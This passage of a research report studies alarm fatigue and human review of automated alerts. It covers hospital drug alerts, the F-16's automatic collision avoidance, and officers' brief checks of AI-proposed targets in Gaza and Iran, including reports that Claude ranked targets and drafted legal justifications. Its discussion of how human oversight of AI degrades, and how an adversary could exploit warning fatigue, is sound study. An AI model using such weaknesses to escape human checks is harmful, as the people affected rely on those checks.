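### The arithmetic of alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the decline in response to alerts when most of them turn out not to matter. Most alerts can turn out not to matter even if the software that produces them is fairly good. Suppose that 2% of a language model's outputs are wrong, and that a warning appears on 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong, and 16 of these trigger a warning. So do 98 of the 980 sound ones. The user sees 114 warnings, of which only 16, or about 14%, are right. In general:

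share of warnings that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)q)

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, s is the share of wrong outputs that trigger a warning, and q is the share of correct outputs that trigger one. In the next table, s stays at 80%, q stays at 10%, and only p changes.

| Outputs that are wrong | Warnings per 1,000 outputs | Of these, right | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
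| 10% | 170 | 80 | 47% |
| 2% | 114 | 16 | 14% |
| 1% | 107 | 8 | 7.5% |
| 0.2% | 101 | 1.6 | 1.6% |

When the model's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the user gets about 11% fewer warnings but 90% fewer correct ones. An officer who reviews 60 items an hour for 12 hours would see about 82 warnings at the 2% error rate, 11 or 12 of them correct. At 0.2%, the officer would see 73, only one of them correct. A better model can therefore make warnings easier to ignore, because they interrupt the officer nearly as often but almost never expose an error. To keep 14% of the warnings correct, the designers would have to cut q from 10% to about 1%. The same arithmetic applies to the uncertainty-triggered friction in DARPA's programme.

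Users who ignore warnings can still let fewer errors through if the model is accurate enough. If users heed every correct warning from the model with a 2% error rate, 4 errors in 1,000 still get through. If they ignore every warning from the model with a 0.2% error rate, only 2 do. But if the better model has a 1% error rate, ignoring its warnings lets 10 errors through, so a modest improvement in the model could leave a headquarters worse off.

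The larger risk is that the error rate rises again after users have formed the habit, perhaps because the unit has moved to an unfamiliar region. If errors went from 0.2% back to 2%, the officer in the example would see almost seven warnings an hour instead of six. The officer would find it hard to tell from that small increase that the model was making ten times as many errors.

A high override rate, like a high approval rate, can reflect careful review. If only 14% of warnings are right, a perfect reviewer would override 86% of them, which is close to many of the hospital rates above.

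Prescribers who see more alerts may also override a larger share of them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) found that prescribers who triggered more than 20 kidney alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70% on average. Reviewers considered 29.4% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. The prescribers with more alerts may have treated different patients, so this comparison can't separate their habits from their caseloads.

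Making alerts more accurate does not guarantee that users will heed them. In a study described in HealthExec's *JAMIA*, reviewers judged that 391 of 487 alerts about patients with acute kidney injury were appropriate to display, a false-positive rate of 20%. Clinicians still overrode 82% of the alerts at first. The researchers concluded that most of these responses were also appropriate, which is possible because a doctor can have good reason to act on a correct alert later or not at all. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most alerts in one customised system were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. A warning therefore has to be both true and worth acting on at that moment, or users will treat it as a nuisance alarm, much as a pilot might resent a collision-avoidance system that intervenes too soon.

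### The trial of a near hard stop

An obvious remedy for ignored warnings is to stop people from continuing. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They studied the combination of warfarin, which thins the blood, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, quotes Strom as calling this combination "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

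HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes a trial in which researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, mostly resident physicians, into two groups. When someone in the first group ordered both drugs for a patient, the system displayed a pop-up saying it could not process the order. The clinician could continue by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. These exceptions made the design a near hard stop. For the second group, the hospitals kept their existing practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber about the combination.

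The near hard stop had a large effect. Clinicians in the first group did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the second group. At the phone call's success rate, the pop-up would have stopped about 26 orders, so it stopped roughly 85 more than that.

But four patients in the first group did not get a drug they needed on time: two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. Strom thought clinicians had probably got distracted partway through and never called the pharmacist. In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston was most concerned about the delayed antibiotic, because it was the best drug for some serious infections. He thought going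 without it was riskier for those patients than taking it with warfarin.

According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed. The university's ethics board still ended the trial in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. About 300 patients a year continued to receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

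The board had at first objected to the trial because it was confident the pop-up would work and thought it unethical to leave the second group with the usual phone call. It agreed on condition that somebody monitor the patients and stop the trial early if any were being harmed. The monitoring then revealed a danger in the pop-up, which the board had expected to be the safer design.

The trial's main measure has two weaknesses that probably make the near hard stop look more effective than it was. It counted an order as successfully stopped if the clinician did not repeat it within 10 minutes. If a pharmacist phoned after 15 minutes and the prescriber then changed the order, that change would not have counted. An order would also have counted as a success if the clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed. On the published numbers, there was about one delayed treatment for every 21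 extra orders that the pop-up stopped. The figures don't show how many bleeds it prevented, so the board could measure the design's harm much more easily than its benefit.

The safeguard was withdrawn because it was too blunt, not because users had gradually weakened it. The pop-up left the clinician with a task to finish later, and busy people lose track of unfinished tasks. The same could happen in a headquarters. If software blocked an order to move a company out of danger until a second officer approved it, the first officer might turn to an incoming report and assume the order had gone out. A safer design would keep the blocked order on the screen and notify the second officer automatically. Strom also thought a simpler process might have reduced the risk of delay.

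### Later reviews of hard stops

Hospitals still use hard stops despite the Penn trial. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines them as alerts that prevent an action or allow it only if a third party overrides the block. According to Bresnick's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, the review covered 32 articles and found improvements in 79% to 88% of studies, depending on the kind of outcome. Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, which let the user continue after giving a reason. Hard stops did better in three and equally well in the fourth, which concerned renewing orders for physical restraints. No study compared how many patients came to harm under each, which would settle whether the extra force is worthwhile.

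Ten studies reported users' opinions, and three of them described poor acceptance. In one, doctors avoided a clinical note template because it required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy, and documentation did not increase. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false values to stay below the alert threshold. In the third, many doctors took the quickest route through a required pain assessment even when this produced contradictory records.

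A false entry is worse than an override because it damages information that other people rely on. An officer who has to state a confidence level before approving a target might learn to enter a figure above 80% to avoid a second review. The log would then show high confidence and few delays, even if the officer had doubts.

Some hospitals avoided this. Where users accepted hard stops, the researchers credited repeated redesign, involving users and responding quickly to complaints, and in one case the rarity of the alerts. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), guidance from a medication-safety organisation, also recommends that doctors and pharmacists help decide where to put hard stops, so that people have less reason to work around them.

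*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a broader review, found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing with alerts. An alert that doctors override nine times in ten can still help if the tenth case is important. But 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies found a benefit, compared with 8 of the 13 randomised trials, so the weaker designs probably exaggerate how well alerts work. Few of the studies measured what happened to patients.

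AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US health-research agency, similarly found moderately strong evidence that decision-support systems reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent harm. The net benefit was hard to estimate because studies seldom measured both the benefits and the side effects.

### What has reduced fatigue

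The best recent data on tiers, which match the strength of an alert to the seriousness of the problem, come from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions, out of about 2.6 million, that the hospital's software flagged in 2024.

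| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Not issued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The hospital didn't assign problems to tiers at random, so part of the difference may reflect how clear the mistakes were. Still, the reminders look like a poor use of doctors' attention. Removing them all would have cut the number of flags by 42% but the number of prescriptions the system stopped by only about 1% (517 of 40,877). The mandatory tier affected only about one prescription in 750, which may be why the hospital could keep it.

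Doctors' responses also depended on the kind of problem. They usually corrected a wrong dose or frequency, and 67.8% of prescriptions flagged for those errors did not go out. The figure was 1.7% for prescriptions flagged because the diagnosis did not justify the drug. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists tightened the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray, and flags for it rose from a few a month to 3,022 in May. Even so, 85% of the year's prescriptions flagged under that rule did not go out in their original form. Volume alone evidently does not make people ignore alerts if each one identifies a specific mistake that takes seconds to fix. A planning tool might do better with "this grid reference is outside the brigade's area" than with "check all locations".

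In the Shanghai system, if a doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning and a pharmacist was online, the software sent the prescription to the pharmacist, but issued it anyway if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. This happened in 295 of 1,384 reviews (21%). Unlike the Penn design, this rule keeps patients from waiting, but it removes the check when the reviewer is busiest. A command post would have to weigh delay against the risk of a missed check for each kind of decision, because a timeout that suits a routine supply request would be reckless for a strike.

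Hospitals have also had some success with fewer, more selective alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system, made the criteria more selective and cut the volume by 75%, after which staff accepted the alerts more readily. If the cut removed no significant alerts, about a third of the remaining ones would have been significant, compared with one in twelve before. The account is secondhand and gives no figure for acceptance, so it supports the idea only modestly.

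A stronger example is an alert for patients whose genes make certain anti-inflammatory painkillers riskier. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports 2,361 of these alerts from 2020 to 2024. Clinicians accepted 63% of them, and the annual rate stayed between 60% and 66%, with no sign of fatigue. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had already taken such a drug and 96% when the patient had not. Emergency staff accepted 72 of 75, which suggests that people under time pressure will heed a rare and relevant warning, although they may have seen more patients who were new to the drugs.

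Patients' medication histories can also help designers remove false alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) examined whether patients had previously received the drug that triggered an allergy alert, since a patient who tolerated it before may not need the warning. Designers can also show alerts only when the doctor presses a button, as the customised system in the 2025 study did for some checks. This avoids interruptions, but a hurried user can skip the button.

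Too many alerts may also lead staff to use safety software less. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, can check each dose against a library of limits, but staff can run the pumps without the library. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026) found that hospitals with more alerts used the library slightly less. The correlation was weak (−0.24), and attempts to exceed the hard limits were not linked to library use.

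### What hospitals have that a command post lacks

Hospital tasks are fairly stable. Warfarin and the antibiotic interact the same way every year, so a hospital can test an alert for months, adjust it and expect the result to last. A language model's errors may change when its supplier updates it or when the command post starts a different kind of operation. An alert that was right 14% of the time in training could be right far more or less often a month later, and nobody would know until someone checked the cases.

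Override rates measured in hospitals may be too optimistic for a headquarters under attack, because hospitals have never had to design alerts to withstand an enemy who wants them to fail. In war, an opponent who understood the warning software could feed it harmless anomalies until the staff stopped checking its alerts, then hide the real deception among them. In the formula, the opponent would be deliberately raising q and lowering s.

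Hospitals also answer to outside bodies. A 2009 US law created incentives for electronic records, and AHRQ notes that a later stage of the programme required hospitals to keep checks for drug interactions and allergies switched on for the entire reporting period. An American hospital could reduce the number of these alerts, but it had a financial reason not to disable them completely. Tang and colleagues explain that regulations in China have made pharmacists primarily responsible for reviewing prescriptions since 2018. Strom's ethics board had insisted that someone look for delays, so it could end a safeguard that was causing them. A commander who wants to remove a slow checking step from a planning tool has no such board, and may have little evidence beyond the staff's complaints.

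## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, interrupts a fighter pilot by taking over the aircraft, flying it clear of the ground, and then giving back control. It may never interrupt a particular pilot, whereas hospital alerts interrupt doctors many times a day. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, the US Air Force integrated Auto GCAS into its fleet in September 2014, after decades of development. Pilots can switch it off and had reason to resent it, but it has stayed in service and spread to other aircraft.

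### Warnings that pilots learned to ignore

Auto GCAS prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, busy with something else, or unconscious because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner et al., 2012) attributes a quarter of the Air Force's fighter losses over forty years to such accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites an Air Force estimate that they account for 75% of F-16 deaths.

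The Air Force first tried warning pilots with lights and sounds. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it and pull up, but a pilot flying low on purpose usually knows where the ground is and finds an early warning annoying. Griffin and colleagues write that pilots learned to ignore the warnings, or missed them because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. Extra training did not prevent ground collisions either.

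Height above the ground is also a poor measure of danger. If an aircraft flying at speed v pulls out of a dive of angle γ at 5 g, gravity offsets about 1 g of the pull, and the height it loses is roughly:

height lost = v²(1 − cos γ) / 4g

At 250 metres a second (about 490 knots), pulling out of a 30-degree dive takes about 213 metres of height, compared with only 6 metres for a 5-degree dive. A warning that always sounded at 463 metres would come 2 seconds before the pull-out had to begin in the steep dive, but 21 seconds before in the shallow one. This calculation leaves out the time needed to roll upright and build up the pull, but it shows why a fixed warning height produces so many nuisance alarms.

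### How the recovery works

Griffin and colleagues describe four steps, and the software repeats the first three continually:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is a roll to wings-level followed by a 5 g pull-up.
2. It uses the aircraft's GPS position and a stored terrain map to find the ground ahead. The search area is usually a fan, which bends into a turn and becomes an octagon in a steep dive. The software divides the area into strips and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a simple profile of the terrain.
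3. It lays the predicted path over this profile. If they touch anywhere, it requests a recovery.
4. The flight controls carry out the recovery and return control to the pilot.

Because the software tests the escape path as well as the current one, it can wait to intervene until escape is about to become impossible. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as that moment approaches, so an alert pilot can act first.

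A mid-1980s version of the system measured only the height of the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. Engineers added the terrain map in 1992 and demonstrated the system on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, but the hardware it needed was too expensive until other upgrades put most of that hardware into the fleet.

### The nuisance budget

The designers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The system therefore stays inactive if preventing a crash might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

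The system ranks avoiding collisions last among its priorities. The FAA VAIL Project justifies the same ranking on the grounds that a system provides no benefit if pilots have switched it off, and that repeated nuisance recoveries could distract or disorient them. The ranking seems to have reduced protection only slightly. Griffin and colleagues say flight tests showed that the system could prevent all of the F-16's past accidents of this kind that happened with the landing gear up. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give a slightly lower design figure of up to 98% of past accidents.

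"Do not impede" was useful because the designers turned it into something they could measure. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Earlier projects had defined a nuisance by height, but this one used time. Lyons and colleagues define the "nuisance budget" as the time between when a recovery stops being a nuisance and when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground.

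In symbols, if a recovery starts t seconds before the last possible moment and the budget is B seconds, an acceptable recovery needs:

0 ≤ t ≤ B

A recovery must start late enough not to annoy the pilot but early enough to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. A warning must also fit the pilot's reaction time into that interval. Suppose pilots tolerate a recovery that starts up to 2 seconds before the last moment it could prevent a crash, but need 3 seconds to respond to a warning. Any warning early enough to prevent a crash would then be a nuisance. An automatic recovery avoids this problem because it does not wait for the pilot to react.

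*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the designers also used a related system in which the pilot triggers the automatic recovery, and that they developed the nuisance criteria from those recoveries. Edwards Air Force Base reports that testers performed more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 project and that engineers then adjusted the predictions and altitude buffers, partly to reduce nuisances further.

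### What pilots thought of it

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), an air-safety presentation, says that Auto GCAS met "fierce resistance" from pilots even though it could save their lives. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory, who studied their reactions, told Air University that the technology "just so happens to take full control of the pilot's aircraft". He contrasted it with the cartoon paper clip that used to appear on office computers and annoyed people because it got in their way and did not share their aims.

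The laboratory's study with NASA and California State University, Northridge, ran from 2012 to 2014, mostly before the system entered service. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards. The pilots' trust depended most on the system avoiding false alarms, and they became much more accepting once they had seen that it could. They also valued its reliability in tests, the warning from the chevrons, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training.

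Test pilots are a favourable sample because they had seen the system work many times, and some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had helped develop it. Evidence from ordinary squadrons is therefore more useful. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and found after the first year that the pilots generally received the system well, although some factors reduced their trust.

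The test-pilot study gives no rate for nuisance activations or for switching the system off, so it cannot show how many pilots left it on. Other evidence suggests that most had little reason to switch it off. In an online survey of 142 operational pilots, 17 (about 12%) said they had experienced an activation. Even if all of these were nuisance activations, 88% of the pilots surveyed would never have had one. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the F-16 has had no accidents of this kind since the system was introduced. That would be unlikely if many pilots routinely flew with it off, but the accident record would not include pilots who switched it off and landed safely.

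Pilots could also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects it to prevent every crash might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The chevrons could make this worse by showing how much lower the pilot can go. The researchers identified this risk but did not observe the behaviour, which could reduce the safeguard's benefit even if the system stays in use.

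### Saves and the spread to other aircraft

The system's successes are easy to recognise, whereas nobody could see the bleeding that the near hard stop in the hospital trial had prevented. In May 2016 a foreign pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in an F-16, and Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft. The Air Force declassified the cockpit video, and AOPA, a pilots' association, reports that the student and his instructor later visited Edwards to meet the system's developers. By then it had saved four lives.

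The latest count comes from the manufacturer rather than the Air Force. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the head of the company's Israeli branch as crediting Auto GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. One of the aircraft presumably had two people on board. Lockheed Martin has an interest in a high number, since it announced the figure along with a sale, but a recording of an aircraft pulling itself out of a dive is much harder to dispute than most claims about accidents prevented.

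The saves seem to have increased demand for the system. The Air Force began putting it on its F-35s in 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites an official estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of a fleet of more than 3,200 F-35s. At about one collision prevented for every 120 aircraft, most pilots will never need the system, so even a small annoyance on every flight would have been hard to justify to them.

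The US Navy was slower to adopt automatic avoidance, though apparently not because pilots disliked it. Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System* reports that the programme's manager was told to install the system after the House committee's version of the 2019 defence bill called for it. He said that installation was not difficult but that testing could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". The Super Hornet then had a system that only warned the pilot. In its 2026 budget request, quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025), the Navy said an automatic system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will now begin installation.

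For older Hornets, the Navy and Marine Corps developed a related system that also recovers the aircraft automatically. Of the 64 test flights that The Defense Post describes, 16 checked that the system would not interfere needlessly over desert or mountains. NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command, says the system improves safety without changing tactics or habits.

Taiwan has been asking for the system for years. Its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which Lockheed Martin had to combine with digital ones before Auto GCAS could work. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that one pilot lost consciousness in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before his wingman's radio calls woke him. Another F-16 crashed into the sea the next month. Taiwan then wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff asking for faster work, and the Americans released new flight software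 for testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). A former instructor warned against blaming the January crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, which would not have worked if the aircraft's mission computer had failed.

### What a planning tool could copy

Auto GCAS requires almost nothing of the pilot on a normal flight, its saves are visible, and the pilot can turn it off. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) counts the pilot's ability to intervene during a recovery as part of "do no harm". The evidence does not show which of these advantages mattered most. The off switch probably helped only because pilots rarely had a reason to use it, whereas officers would turn off a prompt that interrupted them sixty times an hour if they could.

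Pilots also have an unusually strong motive to keep the system because it protects their own lives, whereas a staff officer who accepts a bad draft may endanger people many kilometres away.

The comparison works best for errors that software can detect by calculation, such as the wrong travel times in the Fort Polk drafts. If a draft order gives a convoy one hour to cover 40 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour, software can calculate that the journey takes two. It could interrupt the staff only when a timing is impossible. Most planning mistakes are harder to detect. A terrain map doesn't show whether the enemy will defend a bridge, and unlike fixed terrain, the enemy may be trying to mislead the staff.

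A system can calculate a danger that doesn't exist, as Patriot batteries did when they tracked a nonexistent missile. A pilot usually loses only a few seconds and some height in a needless pull-up, but the damage can't be undone once an interceptor has hit an aircraft. Planning software that mistakenly blocked an urgent order could also do serious harm, so its designers would need to know the consequences of a false intervention before they let it act alone.

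Auto GCAS also replaces the pilot's judgement, working even if the pilot is unconscious, whereas friction is meant to make users exercise their own. Its acceptance therefore shows that military users will let a reliable machine override them for a few seconds, but it is much weaker evidence that they will accept one that repeatedly prompts them to reconsider. A compulsory 30-second step would break the "do not impede" rule on every item, including the correct ones.

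An army could still borrow the idea of a nuisance budget. During an exercise, officers could press a button whenever they wanted to check an AI draft, and designers could use those moments to decide when an automatic prompt should appear. This would work less well than it did in aircraft, where a pilot's comfort limit is useful because an alert pilot can see the ground coming. An officer who over-trusts a draft feels comfortable even when it is wrong, so prompts based on that officer's comfort would be missing where the staff needed them.

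## Human review of machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

Officers who review machine-generated targets in wartime are the closest publicly known parallel to a staff that checks a language model's advice at high tempo. Most public information about them comes from anonymous officers and officials. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published records of how long its reviewers spent on each target.

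### The checks a target should pass

US joint doctrine, the rules that all the armed services share, describes several checks on targets that a staff plans in advance. The right-hand column below shows what each check can do if the intelligence database wrongly lists a school as a naval facility.

| Check | Question for the staff | Effect on the wrongly listed school |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting | Is the intelligence about the target accurate? | Can expose the mistake, if someone looks at recent evidence |
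| Validation | Does the target serve the commander's objectives, and do the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack? | Passes as a naval facility |
| No-strike list | Is the site protected, as schools and hospitals are? | Passes if nobody has entered the school |
| Collateral damage estimate | How many civilians near the target could the chosen weapon harm? | May count the neighbours, but treats the building itself as military |
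| Legal review | Would the attack be lawful on the facts in the file? | Passes if the facts are wrong |
| Approval | Should the commander attack? | The commander sees a target that has passed every check |

Only vetting directly tests the intelligence. The other checks rely on that intelligence, so a wrong record can pass all of them even if everyone does their job.

The no-strike list is a weaker safeguard than it looks for the same reason. According to Bloomberg reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the doctrine treats MIDB, a database from the 1980s, as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists. If nobody has corrected an error in a site's record, checking the no-strike list may only repeat it, much as the second Patriot battery's report repeated the first.

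The doctrine also describes vetting as an "optional process" that a commander may start once the target list exists. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". But a commander can skip an optional check without asking for a waiver, so there may be no memo afterwards. The Pentagon revised this doctrine in April 2026, so the wording may have been different when staff prepared the first targets in Iran.

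The legal duty to verify targets is broader than the doctrine. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that the customary laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. How much checking is feasible under a deadline is open to argument.

### Computer vision and language models in Maven

The Maven Smart System puts much of this work into one program. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combined 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024. In public demonstrations, a user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving data between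 them.

Those transfers slowed targeting unintentionally, and few people will want them back. They may also have given several people a reason to look at the target, but nobody seems to have measured whether that caught mistakes.

The best argument that Maven could improve review comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project. He said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On those rough figures, a target that took 100 minutes got 3 minutes of analysis. If software cut the collecting to 7 minutes, a staff could spend 23 minutes analysing each target and still work more than three times as fast as before. Or the staff could keep the analysis at 3 minutes and process ten times as many targets. CSIS describes the number of strikes on the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, so commanders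 did use the software to strike more, though the figure doesn't show how much analysis each target got.

Maven's computer vision draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage, and a person can then confirm or reject the label. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%. The figure appears to come from Army exercises in or before 2024.

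The language-model tools work mostly with text and ran on Anthropic's Claude when the war began. CSIS, which saw unpublished Palantir documents, describes assistants that analyse files a user uploads and a tool for building new functions without writing code. Military Times reports that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, over-trust could affect the legal review as well, because a military lawyer would start from a fluently written case for the attack.

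These tools need different checks. A reviewer can test a computer-vision label by looking at the picture, but has to read the underlying documents to test a ranking or a legal summary. Both technologies can also pass on an outdated database entry, an error that neither creates.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Israel used AI to propose targets before the United States did so on this scale. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* mentions two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel mainly proposes buildings, and Lavender proposes people.

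Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. It sorts people by patterns in surveillance data and, on this description, is not a language model.

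According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names chosen by Lavender about two weeks into the war and found that roughly 90% belonged to Hamas or a similar group. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's choices without examining the intelligence behind them. For suspected junior militants, the remaining check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One officer said this took a few seconds, because it is easy to tell a man's voice from a woman's.

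One of the six officers reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human". The 20-second figure is that officer's estimate of their own work, though later accounts often present it as the Israeli military's review time.

By this estimate, checking 50 targets at 20 seconds each would take less than 17 minutes. Five minutes on each would take just over four hours, which fits into a working day. Unless this officer had many other duties, the queue alone does not explain the short checks, although it would in the earlier example of a headquarters that expects 60 items an hour. The army's low requirement probably mattered more.

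More time would not have helped much with this check. If 10% of the names were wrong and most of those errors were men, an officer checking for a male voice for ten minutes would miss nearly all the errors that an officer missed in 20 seconds. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, but this is only an extrapolation, because the sample was small and the number of names changed with the score the army required.

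The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it complied with international law and the military's own rules. The officers were describing what they did in practice, so this requirement could have existed without anyone following it. Review logs could show whether analysts followed it, but the military has not published any.

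Later reporting gives some support to the officers' accounts. In December 2024 the Washington Post quoted a soldier as saying that a Lavender prediction had needed two pieces of supporting intelligence from human sources before the war, and only one after it began. The soldier added that poorly supervised troops sometimes attacked without any. In this report's terms, officers had first shortened the check and then, at times, ignored it. In February 2025, Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people once took a day or more to review and approve one air strike, but that the military was now approving hundreds a week.

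The same Associated Press investigation includes a rare example of a reviewer catching a mistake. An intelligence officer found that the only incriminating evidence in several people's profiles was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which listed at least 1,000 students taking exams. The officer caught the error by looking at the evidence, which the check on a target's sex did not require. The military told the Associated Press that its analysts examine targets independently and together with senior officers.

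### What the strike totals show about review time

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Institute reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The pace therefore fell from at least 1,000 targets on the first day to about 410 a day over the next 11 days and about 290 a day after that.

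A rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not measure how long reviewers had for each target, because staffs prepare the first day's targets before a war and many people work on them at once. If 20 people had divided the list and worked for 24 hours, they would have had almost 29 minutes for each target. Over two weeks of 12-hour days, they would have had more than three hours.

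The published rates per officer don't come from Iran, so they don't show how closely people reviewed targets there. CSIS quotes an assessment that about 20 people using Maven in an exercise matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison measures output and not how closely anybody looked at a target. Another common figure is that an officer can approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of one every two minutes. This figure is one targeting officer's estimate of their own speed, reported by Bloomberg in February 2024.

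Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said AI had cut work that once took hours or days down to seconds, and that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which also carried Bloomberg's reporting, gives a narrower account from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the school strike. They said staff had once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's objectives, but did much of this work in several minutes with Maven before the attack on Iran. This is evidence that preparing lists took less time, but it doesn't show how long lawyers, imagery specialists and commanders spent on each target afterwards.

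### How a school stayed on the target list

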